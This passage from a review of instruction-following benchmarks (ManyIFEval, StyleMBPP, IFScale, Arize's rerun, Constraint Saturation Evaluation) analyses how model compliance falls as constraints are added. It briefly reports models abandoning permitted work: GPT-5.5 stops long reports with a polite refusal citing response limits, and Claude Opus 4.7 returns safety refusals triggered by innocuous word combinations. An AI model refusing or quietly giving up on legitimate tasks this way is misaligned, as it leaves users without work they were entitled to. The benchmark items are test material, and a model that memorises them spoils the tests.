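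Claude's per-constraint rate with six rules was still 0.80, which would give an all-pass rate of 0.26 if it were equally likely to break each rule. The actual all-pass rate was 0.01. Claude followed one of the rules only 2% of the time, so it couldn't pass all six more often than that. To average 0.80, it must have followed the other five about 96% of the time.

Harada and colleagues describe the line-length rule as becoming harder as the number of rules increases. Another possible explanation is that it clashes with one particular rule, the license notice. The standard MIT License text has a line of 78 characters. Putting "# " in front of it to make it a Python comment brings it to 80, one over the limit. A model that copies the license into comments without changing the line breaks will therefore fail the line-length rule, even if its own lines of code are short.

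This explanation can be tested roughly against Claude's all-pass rates. Suppose that Claude always failed when a prompt contained both rules, and otherwise followed each rule 96% of the time. If all combinations of rules were equally common, the results would be:

| Number of rules | Prompts with both the license and line-length rules | Expected all-pass rate | Claude's actual all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
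| 2 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The match is close. It doesn't prove that the license caused the failures, but it shows that a single bad pair can produce a steady decline that looks like the effect of adding rules. The rules are compatible, since GPT-4o followed all six in 68% of its responses.

The failures also make the models rank differently on the two tests. Claude's all-pass rate was more than double GPT-4o's on ManyIFEval with ten constraints, but GPT-4o was far ahead on StyleMBPP with six. A threshold measured on one test would therefore be a poor predictor of the threshold on the other.

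### How a judge model flattens the curve

Harada and colleagues compared program checks with a judge model by having GPT-4o judge ManyIFEval responses. The responses were apparently GPT-4o's own, because their program-checked results match its all-pass rates.

| Constraints | All-pass rate, program checks | All-pass rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

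The judge's error grew from 0.24 at five constraints to 0.44 at ten, but there were also more bad responses at ten for it to pass by mistake. If it never rejected a good response, it passed about 56% of the bad ones at both counts, which would mean it was no more lenient at ten.

GPT-4o's all-pass rate drops below 50% at six constraints according to the program checks, but according to the judge it is still well above 50% at ten. If the judge's trend continued, the rate would drop below 50% at about seventeen.

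The judge's scores also hide the drop in GPT-4o's per-constraint rate as constraints are added. Under the product rule, the judge's all-pass rates of 0.815 at five constraints and 0.657 at ten both correspond to a per-constraint rate of 0.96, so GPT-4o appears to follow each constraint equally well at both counts. The program checks show that its per-constraint rate fell from 0.89 to 0.85.

Newer judges still have trouble recognizing violations. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked judges to mark 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated, and compared the results with human labels. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. Marking every constraint as satisfied would have scored 85.0%, because that was the correct label for 555 of them. The judges also often marked partly satisfied constraints as satisfied. Some of the constraints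 concern style and factual accuracy, which are harder to judge than a word count, so judges might make fewer errors on ManyIFEval.

### Predicting the curve from fewer tests

Testing every combination of constraints would take far too many prompts. Harada and colleagues therefore tried to predict all-pass rates with logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The simplest version uses only the number of constraints, n:

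log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × n

Here p is the predicted all-pass rate, and a and b are fitted separately for each model. A negative b means the odds of passing, p / (1 − p), shrink by the same factor with each added constraint.

They fitted the equation on about half the prompts and tested it on different tasks, with five-constraint combinations that were not in the first half. The average error on ManyIFEval was 0.04 at five constraints and 0.02 at ten. Adding the identity of each prompt's constraints to the regression barely improved the results. About 50 tasks at each constraint count were enough for stable estimates, for a total of 500 prompts for ManyIFEval and 300 for StyleMBPP.

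These are predictions of average all-pass rates over many prompts, so a developer can't use them to determine whether a particular set of rules will work. A regression that uses only the number of rules gives the same prediction for every pair of rules, including the license and line-length rules.

Predictions were also much worse when the regression had to go beyond the counts it was fitted on. These are the average errors for ten constraints on ManyIFEval:

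| Counts used for fitting | Error at ten constraints |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.15 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.09 |
| 1 to 9 | 0.03 |

Guessing the six models' average of 0.19 for every model would give an error of 0.17, so an error of 0.15 is barely better. The error of 0.03 is much lower, but predicting that each model's rate at ten constraints will equal its rate at nine would be off by only about 0.05.

The extrapolation can be wrong, as it is for GPT-4o. The equation, when fitted to GPT-4o's rates for one to five constraints, predicts an all-pass rate of about 0.07 at ten constraints, a third of the actual 0.21. The model's odds of passing fell quickly over the first few constraints and more slowly after that, but the equation assumes a constant rate of decline.

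On StyleMBPP, a regression fitted on prompts with one to three rules mispredicted the rate at six rules by 0.14 on average, and the error varied widely between models. This is consistent with some models failing because two rules clash, since any given pair rarely appears in prompts with only two or three rules.

### Does the model still do the task?

ManyIFEval doesn't check whether the writing is any good, but StyleMBPP's test cases show whether the code works.

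Harada and colleagues describe the share of working code as relatively stable when they add rules. In the Japanese paper, GPT-4o mini solved 76% of the problems with no added rules, 75% with one and 72% with six.

*SWE-IF* reports a loss of about the same size but describes it as a notable decline. It tested 31 models on two sets of more than 1,000 programming problems each. With five style rules, the average share of problems solved fell by 5.85% on one set and 6.61% on the other, relative to the score without rules. By the same measure, GPT-4o mini's drop from 76% to 72% is a fall of 5.3%. Results varied widely between models. On the first set, Claude 4 Opus did slightly better with five rules than with none, while o4-mini lost 9.6%. o4-mini lost 12.3% on the second set, which uses contest problems.

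#### Constraints taken from the model's own correct answers

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, looked for this kind of loss directly. They first gave each model a set of problems and kept only those it solved. They then drew five constraints from each correct answer, one each on method, length, style, keywords and structure. For example, if the answer had 20 sentences, the new prompt might ask for at least 18. They gave the model the same problem again with these constraints added. Its first answer had already shown that it could solve the problem while meeting all five.

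All 21 models failed some problems they had previously solved. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage each still solved. The multi-step questions require combining several facts.

| Model | Math | Multi-step questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

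Some of the failures were mistakes in reasoning. Asked how many crabs three people had altogether, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46, but added them up to 86 instead of 122. Others came from following a constraint too literally. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function with a given name and include the word "close" in a function or variable name. It put the word in the required function's name, which made the name wrong, although the logic was correct.

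In a separate experiment on math problems, Qi and colleagues raised the number of required keywords from one to sixteen. Eight models included over 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords.

These losses look larger than those in *SWE-IF* partly because Qi and colleagues leave out problems that a model failed before the constraints were added. In *SWE-IF*, a model can offset some of its losses by solving such problems after the constraints are added, but Qi and colleagues' count excludes these gains.

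Any change to a prompt can also turn some correct answers into wrong ones. Qi and colleagues tested this by rewording math problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding any constraints. Six models still solved 94.6% of the problems on average, compared with 89.4% when the prompts included the five constraints, so about half of the loss appeared with rewording alone. They did not report the same comparison for code or multi-step questions, where the losses were largest, so it's unclear how much of those losses the constraints caused.

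Other studies suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on the model. *SciMIF* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B were generally more accurate on science questions without added constraints. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) studied a single requirement, an output format such as JSON or LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open-weight models (models anyone can download) by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no average loss. For the open models, answering freely first and then formatting the answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

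## IFScale: from 500 required words in 2025 to thousands in 2026

Reaching hundreds of constraints is easier when they are all of one kind. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* with IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include every word on a given list. The list grows from 10 words to 500 in steps of 10. Each word is one constraint, so the type of constraint stays the same as the list gets longer.

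### Choosing the words and filtering the reports

Jaroslawicz and colleagues took the words from annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They had o4-mini, a small reasoning model, pick out candidate terms, then removed duplicates, very rare words and near-synonyms. They kept the 500 remaining terms that were hardest for another small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to predict. The list ranges from "stock" and "revenue" to "subrogation" and "electromyography".

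IFScale uses five samples of words for each list length, balanced for difficulty, so each model writes 250 reports. At 500 words, every sample contains the whole vocabulary, so the five prompts can differ only in word order. A program then checks each report for the required words. It ignores capitalization but rejects other forms of a word, so "subsidies" does not count as "subsidy".

A model could satisfy every constraint by copying out the list. The prompt forbids this, and the model has to try again if its response contains a run of ten or more single words separated by commas, has fewer than 20 words, or is incoherent according to o4-mini.

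In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) objects that the scores therefore cover only the reports a judge model accepted. The demand for coherence also makes the task harder as the list grows, because each word has to fit into the same text as all the others. Jaroslawicz and colleagues do not report how many attempts each model needed, so it is unclear how much the filter raised the scores.

The filter is also fairly lenient. The paper prints a report that Grok 3 wrote with 500 required words and calls it highly coherent, even though the company in the report builds batteries, provides healthcare, runs supercenters and streams television, and has dealt with a subpoena, a possible foreclosure and a defamation complaint.

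### Scores for 20 models

The score is the per-constraint rate, averaged over five reports. Every model in the table scored at least 94% with ten required words. The o3 figures are for high reasoning effort, and the Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 figures are for the versions without reasoning.

| Model | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
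| o3 | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Grok 3 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100.0% | 94.6% | 67.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93.6% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
| Grok 3 mini | 99.2% | 92.8% | 56.6% | 36.4% |
| o4-mini | 99.6% | 97.8% | 86.8% | 34.4% |
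| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 82.0% | 50.7% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 86.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.4% | 50.4% | 34.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93.2% | 80.0% | 44.5% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.8% | 77.6% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 72.8% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6% | 41.8% | 18.3% | 10.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
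| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score with 500 required words, 68% according to the paper's abstract. But with 250 required words, o3 was well ahead of it.

These scores would be much lower as all-pass rates. Grok 3 scored 98.8% at 100 required words, so its average report lacked 1.2 of them. Under the product rule, only about 30% of its reports would include all 100. At 50 words, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 were the only models in the table to include every required word in all five reports.

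With five reports per point, one odd result can also move the average a lot. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 27.7% at 500 required words, with a standard deviation of 40.4 points. One report containing all the required words and four containing about a tenth of them would give these figures. If that is what happened, the complete report may have been a disguised list that got past the filter.

### Three curve shapes

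Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost perfect up to 150 required words or more and then declined, which Jaroslawicz and colleagues call threshold decay. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly steady pace (linear decay). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout lost about half of their score or more by 100 words and then leveled off (exponential decay).

Converting the scores into the average number of required words in each report changes the picture:

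| Model | Shape | List of 50 | List of 100 | List of 250 | List of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flat, then falling | 50 | 98 | 245 | 314 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flat, then falling | 50 | 98 | 212 | 345 |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 49 | 95 | 185 | 245 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Linear | 50 | 95 | 182 | 264 |
| GPT-4o | Fast early decay | 41 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Fast early decay | 39 | 43 | 42 | 43 |
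| Llama 4 Scout | Fast early decay | 27 | 27 | 23 | 34 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 of the required words however many the prompt listed, so its score fell as the list grew. A constant 42 words would give a score of 8.4% at 500 words, close to its actual 8.5%, whereas an exponential curve through its scores at 100 and 250 words would give about 3%. Its response time stayed between 9 and 12 seconds, so it probably wrote reports of about the same length each time and included as many of the words as fit.

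Jaroslawicz and colleagues suggest that scores of 7% to 15% are a floor for these models. But if Haiku kept including about 42 words, its score would drop to about 4% at 1,000 required words. There may be a real floor, since any business report is likely to use a few of the words, such as "revenue" and "financial", even if the prompt didn't require them.

Report length matters for the strongest models too. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so roughly every third word had to come from the list. The coherence scores of o3 and o4-mini fell below the pass mark of 6 out of 10 when many words were required, while most other models' scores dipped only slightly. On average, o4-mini spent 436 seconds on a report with 250 required words but only 29 seconds on one with 500, and the number of required words it included dropped from 217 to 172. Some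 of the steep fall in these two models' curves may therefore come from the models doing less work on the longest lists, rather than from a limit on how many words they can track.

The first two shapes are hard to tell apart. GPT-4.1, a "linear" model, was also nearly flat up to 100 required words. The paper fits no equations to the curves, so the labels only describe how they look. Reasoning doesn't reliably predict the shape either, because Grok 3 did almost as well as o3 at 500 words without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 fell below 50% by 250 words despite reasoning.

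### Missing words and altered words

IFScale sorts failures into omissions, where the word is absent, and modifications, where the report has a variant such as "strategic" instead of "strategy". GPT-4.1 made equal numbers of each with 50 required words, but more than five omissions for every modification with 500. Llama 4 Scout made 35 omissions for every modification with 500. On mid-length lists, models tended to miss later words more often than earlier ones.

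The ratios probably overstate how often models dropped a word entirely. A variant counts as a modification only if it shares at least the first 80% of the required word's letters. The paper's example of a modification, "accountable" for "accountability", shares only the first nine of 14 letters, so it would count as an omission under this rule.

### Arize's rerun with newer models

By November 2025, curves like these had become a rule of thumb. Kyle (2025) wrote in *Writing a good CLAUDE.md*, a guide to the instruction files that coding agents read, that leading reasoning models can follow about 150 to 200 instructions with reasonable consistency. Kyle counted about 50 in the built-in prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that users should add as few as possible. This rule assumes that every instruction is equivalent to including a word in a report.

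Laurie Voss heard the same figure in a conference talk, traced it to IFScale and reran the test in May 2026 for Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes the results.

Arize first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompt, vocabulary and number of runs. The curves had the same shapes, but scores differed from the originals by less than 3 points on short lists and by about 10 points at 500 words. Arize attributes these differences to the noise of a five-run test. That is plausible for Claude Sonnet 4, whose original scores at 500 words had a standard deviation of 10.2 points. The standard deviations for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 5.0 and 2.6 points, so a ten-point gap between two five-run averages would be hard to explain by chance.

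Retries might explain some of the difference. Arize made 250 or 251 calls to each older model, almost exactly one per report, so it could not have made the repeated attempts in the original design.

The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize kept lengthening the list and ended up with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The next table gives the results for the four newer models. The call counts include trial runs, and the count for Claude Opus 4.7 is especially high because that model also judged the reports' coherence.

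| Model | Calls | Result | Main problem on the longest lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 99% through 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000 | Unfinished reports with a polite refusal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 120 | Very high up to 5,000, then erratic | Output budget spent on reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,326 | About half of the words at 5,000 | Safety refusals, and some missing words |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 | Begins dropping words near 750, nearly half missing at 2,000 | Missing words |

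The whole experiment took 2,345 calls and cost $209. At five runs per list length, DeepSeek's 56 calls would cover at most eleven lengths, so its breaking point of 750 is approximate.

The longer lists also changed the task. Even at o3's density of one required word in three, a report with 5,000 required words would need to be at least 15,000 words long, so the test increasingly measures whether a model can write something very long. Arize doesn't explain how it chose the additional words, and they may suit a business report less well than the original 500. It also gives no coherence scores, and without a strict coherence requirement the task is close to copying the list.

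Arize intended to write a formal paper, but neither that paper nor an independent rerun on later models seems to have appeared by December 2026. In October 2026, Kutomanov still gave IFScale's 500 required words as the largest scale among the studies reviewed.

### When there is no finished report

In the original test, models mostly failed by leaving out required words. Three of the four newer models also failed in ways that make it harder to tell how many required words they could handle.

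#### Safety refusals

Claude Opus 4.7 often returned an error instead of a report. Arize's best explanation is that a safety filter reacted to combinations of words, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Longer lists contain far more combinations, with about 125,000 possible pairs in a list of 500 words and about 12.5 million in a list of 5,000. Arize removed suspicious words with OpenAI's moderation tool but still had to retry many prompts.

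The curve for Claude therefore shows the share of required words it included when it answered. Suppose it answered half of the prompts at a given list length and included 80% of the words each time. The curve would show 80%, but the average over all prompts, counting refusals as zero, would be 40%. The list length at which refusals begin depends mostly on which words are in the list, so it could be very different with another vocabulary of the same size.

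#### Polite refusals

On very long lists, GPT-5.5 sometimes began the report and then stopped. In one message, it wrote that a complete report with 4,000 exact terms and a coherent structure would exceed the interface's "practical response limits". Its curve also dips at 4,000 terms, and a refusal like this may have caused the dip.

A half-finished report scores low because it contains only a fraction of the required words, but that score doesn't measure how many the model could have included if it had continued. The scoring can also treat similar refusals differently, because IFScale's original filter retries a refusal only if it is under 20 words, and GPT-5.5's message alone is longer than that. Arize warns that such failures are easy to miss, since a user has to read the whole output to find out whether the model gave up.

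#### Output budgets spent on reasoning

With more than 5,000 required words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and produced little or no visible report. This can happen whenever one limit covers both the reasoning and the answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes such a limit on Anthropic's models, where an answer cut off before the end is unusable.

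A breakdown like this depends partly on the settings. In the original IFScale results, raising o3's reasoning effort from medium to high improved its score with 500 required words from 51.6% to 62.8%. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, found a larger effect when both the effort and the token limit were raised. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 tasks at its default effort with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and 57 at maximum effort with a limit of 393,216. A higher limit might also have moved Gemini's breaking point, though more effort under the same limit could make it run out of tokens sooner.

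A fuller result would include both the share of prompts that led to a finished report and the share of required words those reports contained. For someone who needs the report, a refusal is as much of a failure as a missing word, but it has a different remedy. Some recent studies keep the necessary records. For example, *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), which measures how consistently models analyze customer feedback, records invalid attempts instead of rerunning a test until one passes.

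### Is it a tenfold gain in following instructions?

Arize says that models began losing track at around 200 to 300 instructions a year earlier, and that the boundary is now closer to 2,000. This is a reasonable summary for the task of including words, but the size of the gain depends on the models and the cutoff. The table compares older and newer models from the same companies, using interpolation for Claude Opus 4.

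| Older and newer model | Cutoff | Older threshold | Newer threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and V4 Pro | 50% | Just under 250 | Just over 2,000 | At least 8 times |
| Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.7 | 50% | About 440 | About 5,000 | About 11 times |
| o3 and GPT-5.5 | 99% | Between 50 and 100 | At least 5,000 | At least 50 times |

The Claude comparison excludes refusals, and the GPT-5.5 comparison omits the dip at 4,000 words. Even at a score of 99%, a report misses on average about 50 of 5,000 required words. Unless the missing words were concentrated in a few reports, GPT-5.5's all-pass rate at 5,000 words would be close to zero.

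Including a word is also an unusually easy constraint to meet, because the model can put the word anywhere in the report and nothing it writes later can undo this. A ban on commas gets harder to meet as the text gets longer, because a single comma anywhere breaks it. Required words rarely contradict each other, and IFScale sets no length limit, so a model can add a sentence to fit in a missing word. The kettle note in the first section has a 60-word limit, so a model can't keep adding sentences to it.

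Models follow other kinds of instruction much less reliably. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested the rules that developers give to coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of them, GPT-5.5 83.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.4%. These figures are averages and don't show how compliance changes as rules are added, but they do show that a model can include 99% of 5,000 required words and still break about one coding rule in six. The models also rank differently on this test, with Claude ahead of GPT-5.5.

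Arize acknowledges that its test is only a proxy and doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long file. But it also tells developers that a prompt with 2,000 instructions will probably work, and that they can now confidently put long, detailed instructions in a single file.

Some separate evidence suggests that long files do little harm. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions with instruction files of different designs and told the agent to begin every function with a particular comment. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference to how often it did so. But McMillan measured compliance with only that one simple rule, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would have followed hundreds of others in the same file.

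## Constraint Saturation Evaluation: 36 kinds of constraint, up to twelve at once

Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE) combines up to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types, many of which affect the whole response. IFScale used up to 500 constraints, all of one type. A program checks every CSE constraint. The results cover 15 models, including several from 2026.

The types fall into eight groups:

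| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 6 | Write exactly a given number of sentences |
| Lexical | 6 | Never use a given letter |
| Word-level | 5 | Never use the same word twice |
| Ordering | 4 | Start the sentences in alphabetical order |
| Format | 4 | Include a table of a given size |
| Numerical | 4 | Include whole numbers that add up to a given total |
| Relational | 4 | Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before |
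| Meta | 3 | State the response's own word count correctly |

### How the prompts are made

For each number of constraints, a script draws a random set of types, fills in details such as the required word count, shuffles the order and adds a topic. One of Vasileva's examples, with four constraints, asks for a short essay about renewable energy that:

- never uses the letter e
- has exactly three paragraphs, each with at least two sentences
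- uses only words of one to eight characters
- includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind"

The essay can't include the name of its subject, "renewable energy", because both words contain an e. The actual prompts should be slightly easier, since they ban only letters ranked fifth to fifteenth by frequency.

Many random sets of constraints have no solution, so a compatibility checker screens them. For example, it rejects a set that requires six sentences of at least ten words each and exactly 50 words in total. The script keeps drawing sets until it has enough prompts. The full test has 4,527 prompts, including some that are deliberately impossible.

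### Half-lives of 15 models

Vasileva summarizes each model by its compositional half-life, k*, the smallest number of constraints at which its all-pass rate falls below 50%. The last column below is the half-life the product rule would give, based on the model's per-constraint rate at each number of constraints.

| Model | Half-life | Per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | Per-constraint rate, 8 constraints | Half-life under the product rule |
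|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 78.9% | 66.3% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 90.5% | 30.2% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 78.1% | 53.8% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 77.6% | 24.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 68.4% | 23.3% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 65.1% | 42.7% | 2 |
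| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 64.3% | 45.9% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 56.8% | 44.0% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 56.2% | 41.2% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2 | 54.9% | 40.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models have a half-life of three or less, and 13 of the 15 fail more than half of the prompts at four constraints or fewer. Vasileva concludes that reliable performance breaks down beyond five or six constraints "across all 15 models tested", but that describes only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

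The paper also calls k* the number of constraints a model can reliably handle, but at k* the model already fails more often than it passes. A stricter cutoff gives a much smaller number. Vasileva puts GPT-5.5's limit at about six constraints for a 90% target, but the paper's own results rule this out, because GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of individual constraints when there were six, and its all-pass rate can't be higher than that. The product rule gives an all-pass rate of about 92% for two constraints and 80% for three, so two is a better estimate.

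These half-lives are also specific to CSE's constraints, which are unusually hard. Kimi K2.6 has a half-life of one because it failed more than half of the single-constraint prompts.

### Is there a phase transition?

Vasileva fitted two curves to the average results of the 15 models:

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

all-pass rate = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

Here k is the number of constraints. With each added constraint, the per-constraint rate loses 7.8% of its value and the all-pass rate loses about 31%, ignoring the tiny constant at the end. The table shows both curves and what the product rule would predict from the first.

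| Constraints | Per-constraint rate | All-pass rate | Per-constraint rate to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 66.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| 4 | 56.4% | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 48.0% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 40.8% | 5.2% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 2.6% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 29.5% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |

The per-constraint curve predicts the average across models well. Vasileva fitted it on one to eight constraints, and its average error on nine to twelve was 0.2 percentage points. The curves fitted to individual models were less accurate. At twelve constraints, ten of the 15 models scored higher than their curves predicted, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower.

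The paper's title calls the collapse a phase transition, a term from physics for a sudden change such as water freezing. The term also has an established meaning for constraint satisfaction problems, in which values must obey a set of restrictions, as in a timetable with no clashes. Prosser (1996), in *An empirical study of phase transitions in binary constraint satisfaction problems*, generated such problems at random and tightened the restrictions. At a critical tightness, the problems changed from solvable to unsolvable and became much harder to solve. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues, in *Scaling Effects in the CSP Phase Transition*, likewise describe a rapid change, around one critical value, in the chance that a problem has a solution.

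Vasileva's all-pass curve has no critical value. It is exponential, so it falls by the same proportion with each added constraint, halving about every 1.8 constraints. In percentage points, the largest drop comes at the start. The second constraint lowers the rate by nearly 22 points and the sixth by about five, with no sudden change at five or six. GPT-5.5's results show no sudden drop at its half-life either. Its per-constraint rate was 85.8% at six constraints, 83.8% at seven and 80.2% at eight, and its largest drop came at twelve.

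Vasileva uses the term for the widening gap between the two curves, but acknowledges that simple multiplication can produce it, so the gap alone isn't evidence of a sudden change.

Replacing a pass-or-fail measure with a continuous one can test whether a jump is real. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how language models acquire grammar during training, notes that many apparent breakthroughs become straight lines when measured this way, although its own did not. CSE's per-constraint rate, which gives models credit for partial success, declines gently without a jump.

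Vasileva also compares the limit of five or six constraints with the classic estimates of human working memory, about seven items or about four, but does not claim a shared mechanism. The resemblance depends on the 50% cutoff, the choice of constraints and the focus on the best two models. The half-life on the fitted average curve is two constraints.

In an abstract of the work for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Vasileva reported that performance fell exponentially and then leveled off at about 16%. That version used 30 constraint types and 14 text models. With 36 types and 15 models, the average per-constraint curve does not level off in this way.

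### Do constraints fail independently?

The full paper attributes the collapse to independent failures multiplying together, and rules out constraints interfering with each other in pairs. The evidence is φ (phi), a measure of how often two constraints fail in the same response. If A fails in a share a of responses, B fails in a share b, and both fail in a share c, then:

φ = (c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

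If two constraints each fail half the time and their failures are independent, φ is 0 and both fail in 25% of responses. With Vasileva's average φ of 0.067, both would fail in 26.7%, barely more than by chance.

Vasileva calculated φ for 601 of the 630 possible pairs, separately for each model, and then took the median across models. Each comparison used prompts with the same number of constraints, because all constraints fail more often in longer lists and could otherwise seem linked. For 54% of pairs, φ was between −0.05 and 0.05. Only one pair was below −0.05, so hardly any constraints help each other.

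The exceptions with a high φ are pairs of constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, one constraint requires an exact number of sentences, and another requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word. A response with one sentence too many breaks both, and their φ is 0.501. Two constraints on the numbers in the text have a φ of 0.490. On average, pairs that depend on the same feature have a φ of 0.113, nearly twice the 0.058 of other pairs.

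#### The averages don't multiply

Multiplying the average success rates gives an all-pass rate that is far too low, though multiplying success rates should be roughly accurate if failures are nearly independent. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of individual constraints, which predicts an all-pass rate of 0.407⁸, or less than 0.1%. The actual rate was 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

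Much of the gap comes from averaging strong and weak models together. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power gives 17.1% for GPT-5.5, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and under 1% for each of the others. These predictions average 1.5%, about 20 times the first estimate, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that average.

Differences between prompts can produce the remaining gap, between 1.5% and 5.7%, in the same way. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint 95% of the time in half of the eight-constraint prompts and 65% of the time in the other half. Its average is 80%, like GPT-5.5's, which would predict an all-pass rate of 0.80⁸, or 17%. But it passes 66% of the first half and 3% of the second, or about 35% overall. CSE's prompts do differ this much, because some contain only constraint types that models usually satisfy, while others include an exact character count, which models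 almost always fail.

Weak correlations also add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. Under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair would raise GPT-5.5's predicted all-pass rate from 17% to 24%. So "nearly independent" fairly describes most pairs, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a response will pass all eight constraints.

The product rule predicts the half-life correctly for 12 of the 15 models, though this is easy for those that start barely above 50%. For the top three, its prediction is one or two constraints too low, so these models are more likely to satisfy every constraint at once than you would expect from their per-constraint rates.

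This also explains why the average all-pass curve is so close to exponential. If every model and prompt were alike, the curve would drop faster and faster, as in the last column of the table of curves, because a falling per-constraint rate would be multiplied by itself more and more times. The actual curve drops more slowly because the responses that still pass at eight or ten constraints come increasingly from the best models and the easiest prompts.

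Vasileva makes a similar comparison, subtracting the all-pass rate predicted under independence from the actual rate. The difference, which the paper calls synergy, falls from 26 points at one constraint to one point at twelve. It should be zero at one constraint, because a single constraint has nothing to interact with. The prediction evidently uses success rates averaged over all numbers of constraints, which are too low for short lists and too high for long ones. The paper calls the synergy an artifact. Because of the same averaging, the one-point difference at twelve isn't good evidence that the results converge to independence.

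#### Independence in other tests

*ComplexIF* found the same departure from the product rule with far fewer constraints. Every model did better than independence predicted, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three. Its explanation is that constraints on the same task share that task's difficulty.

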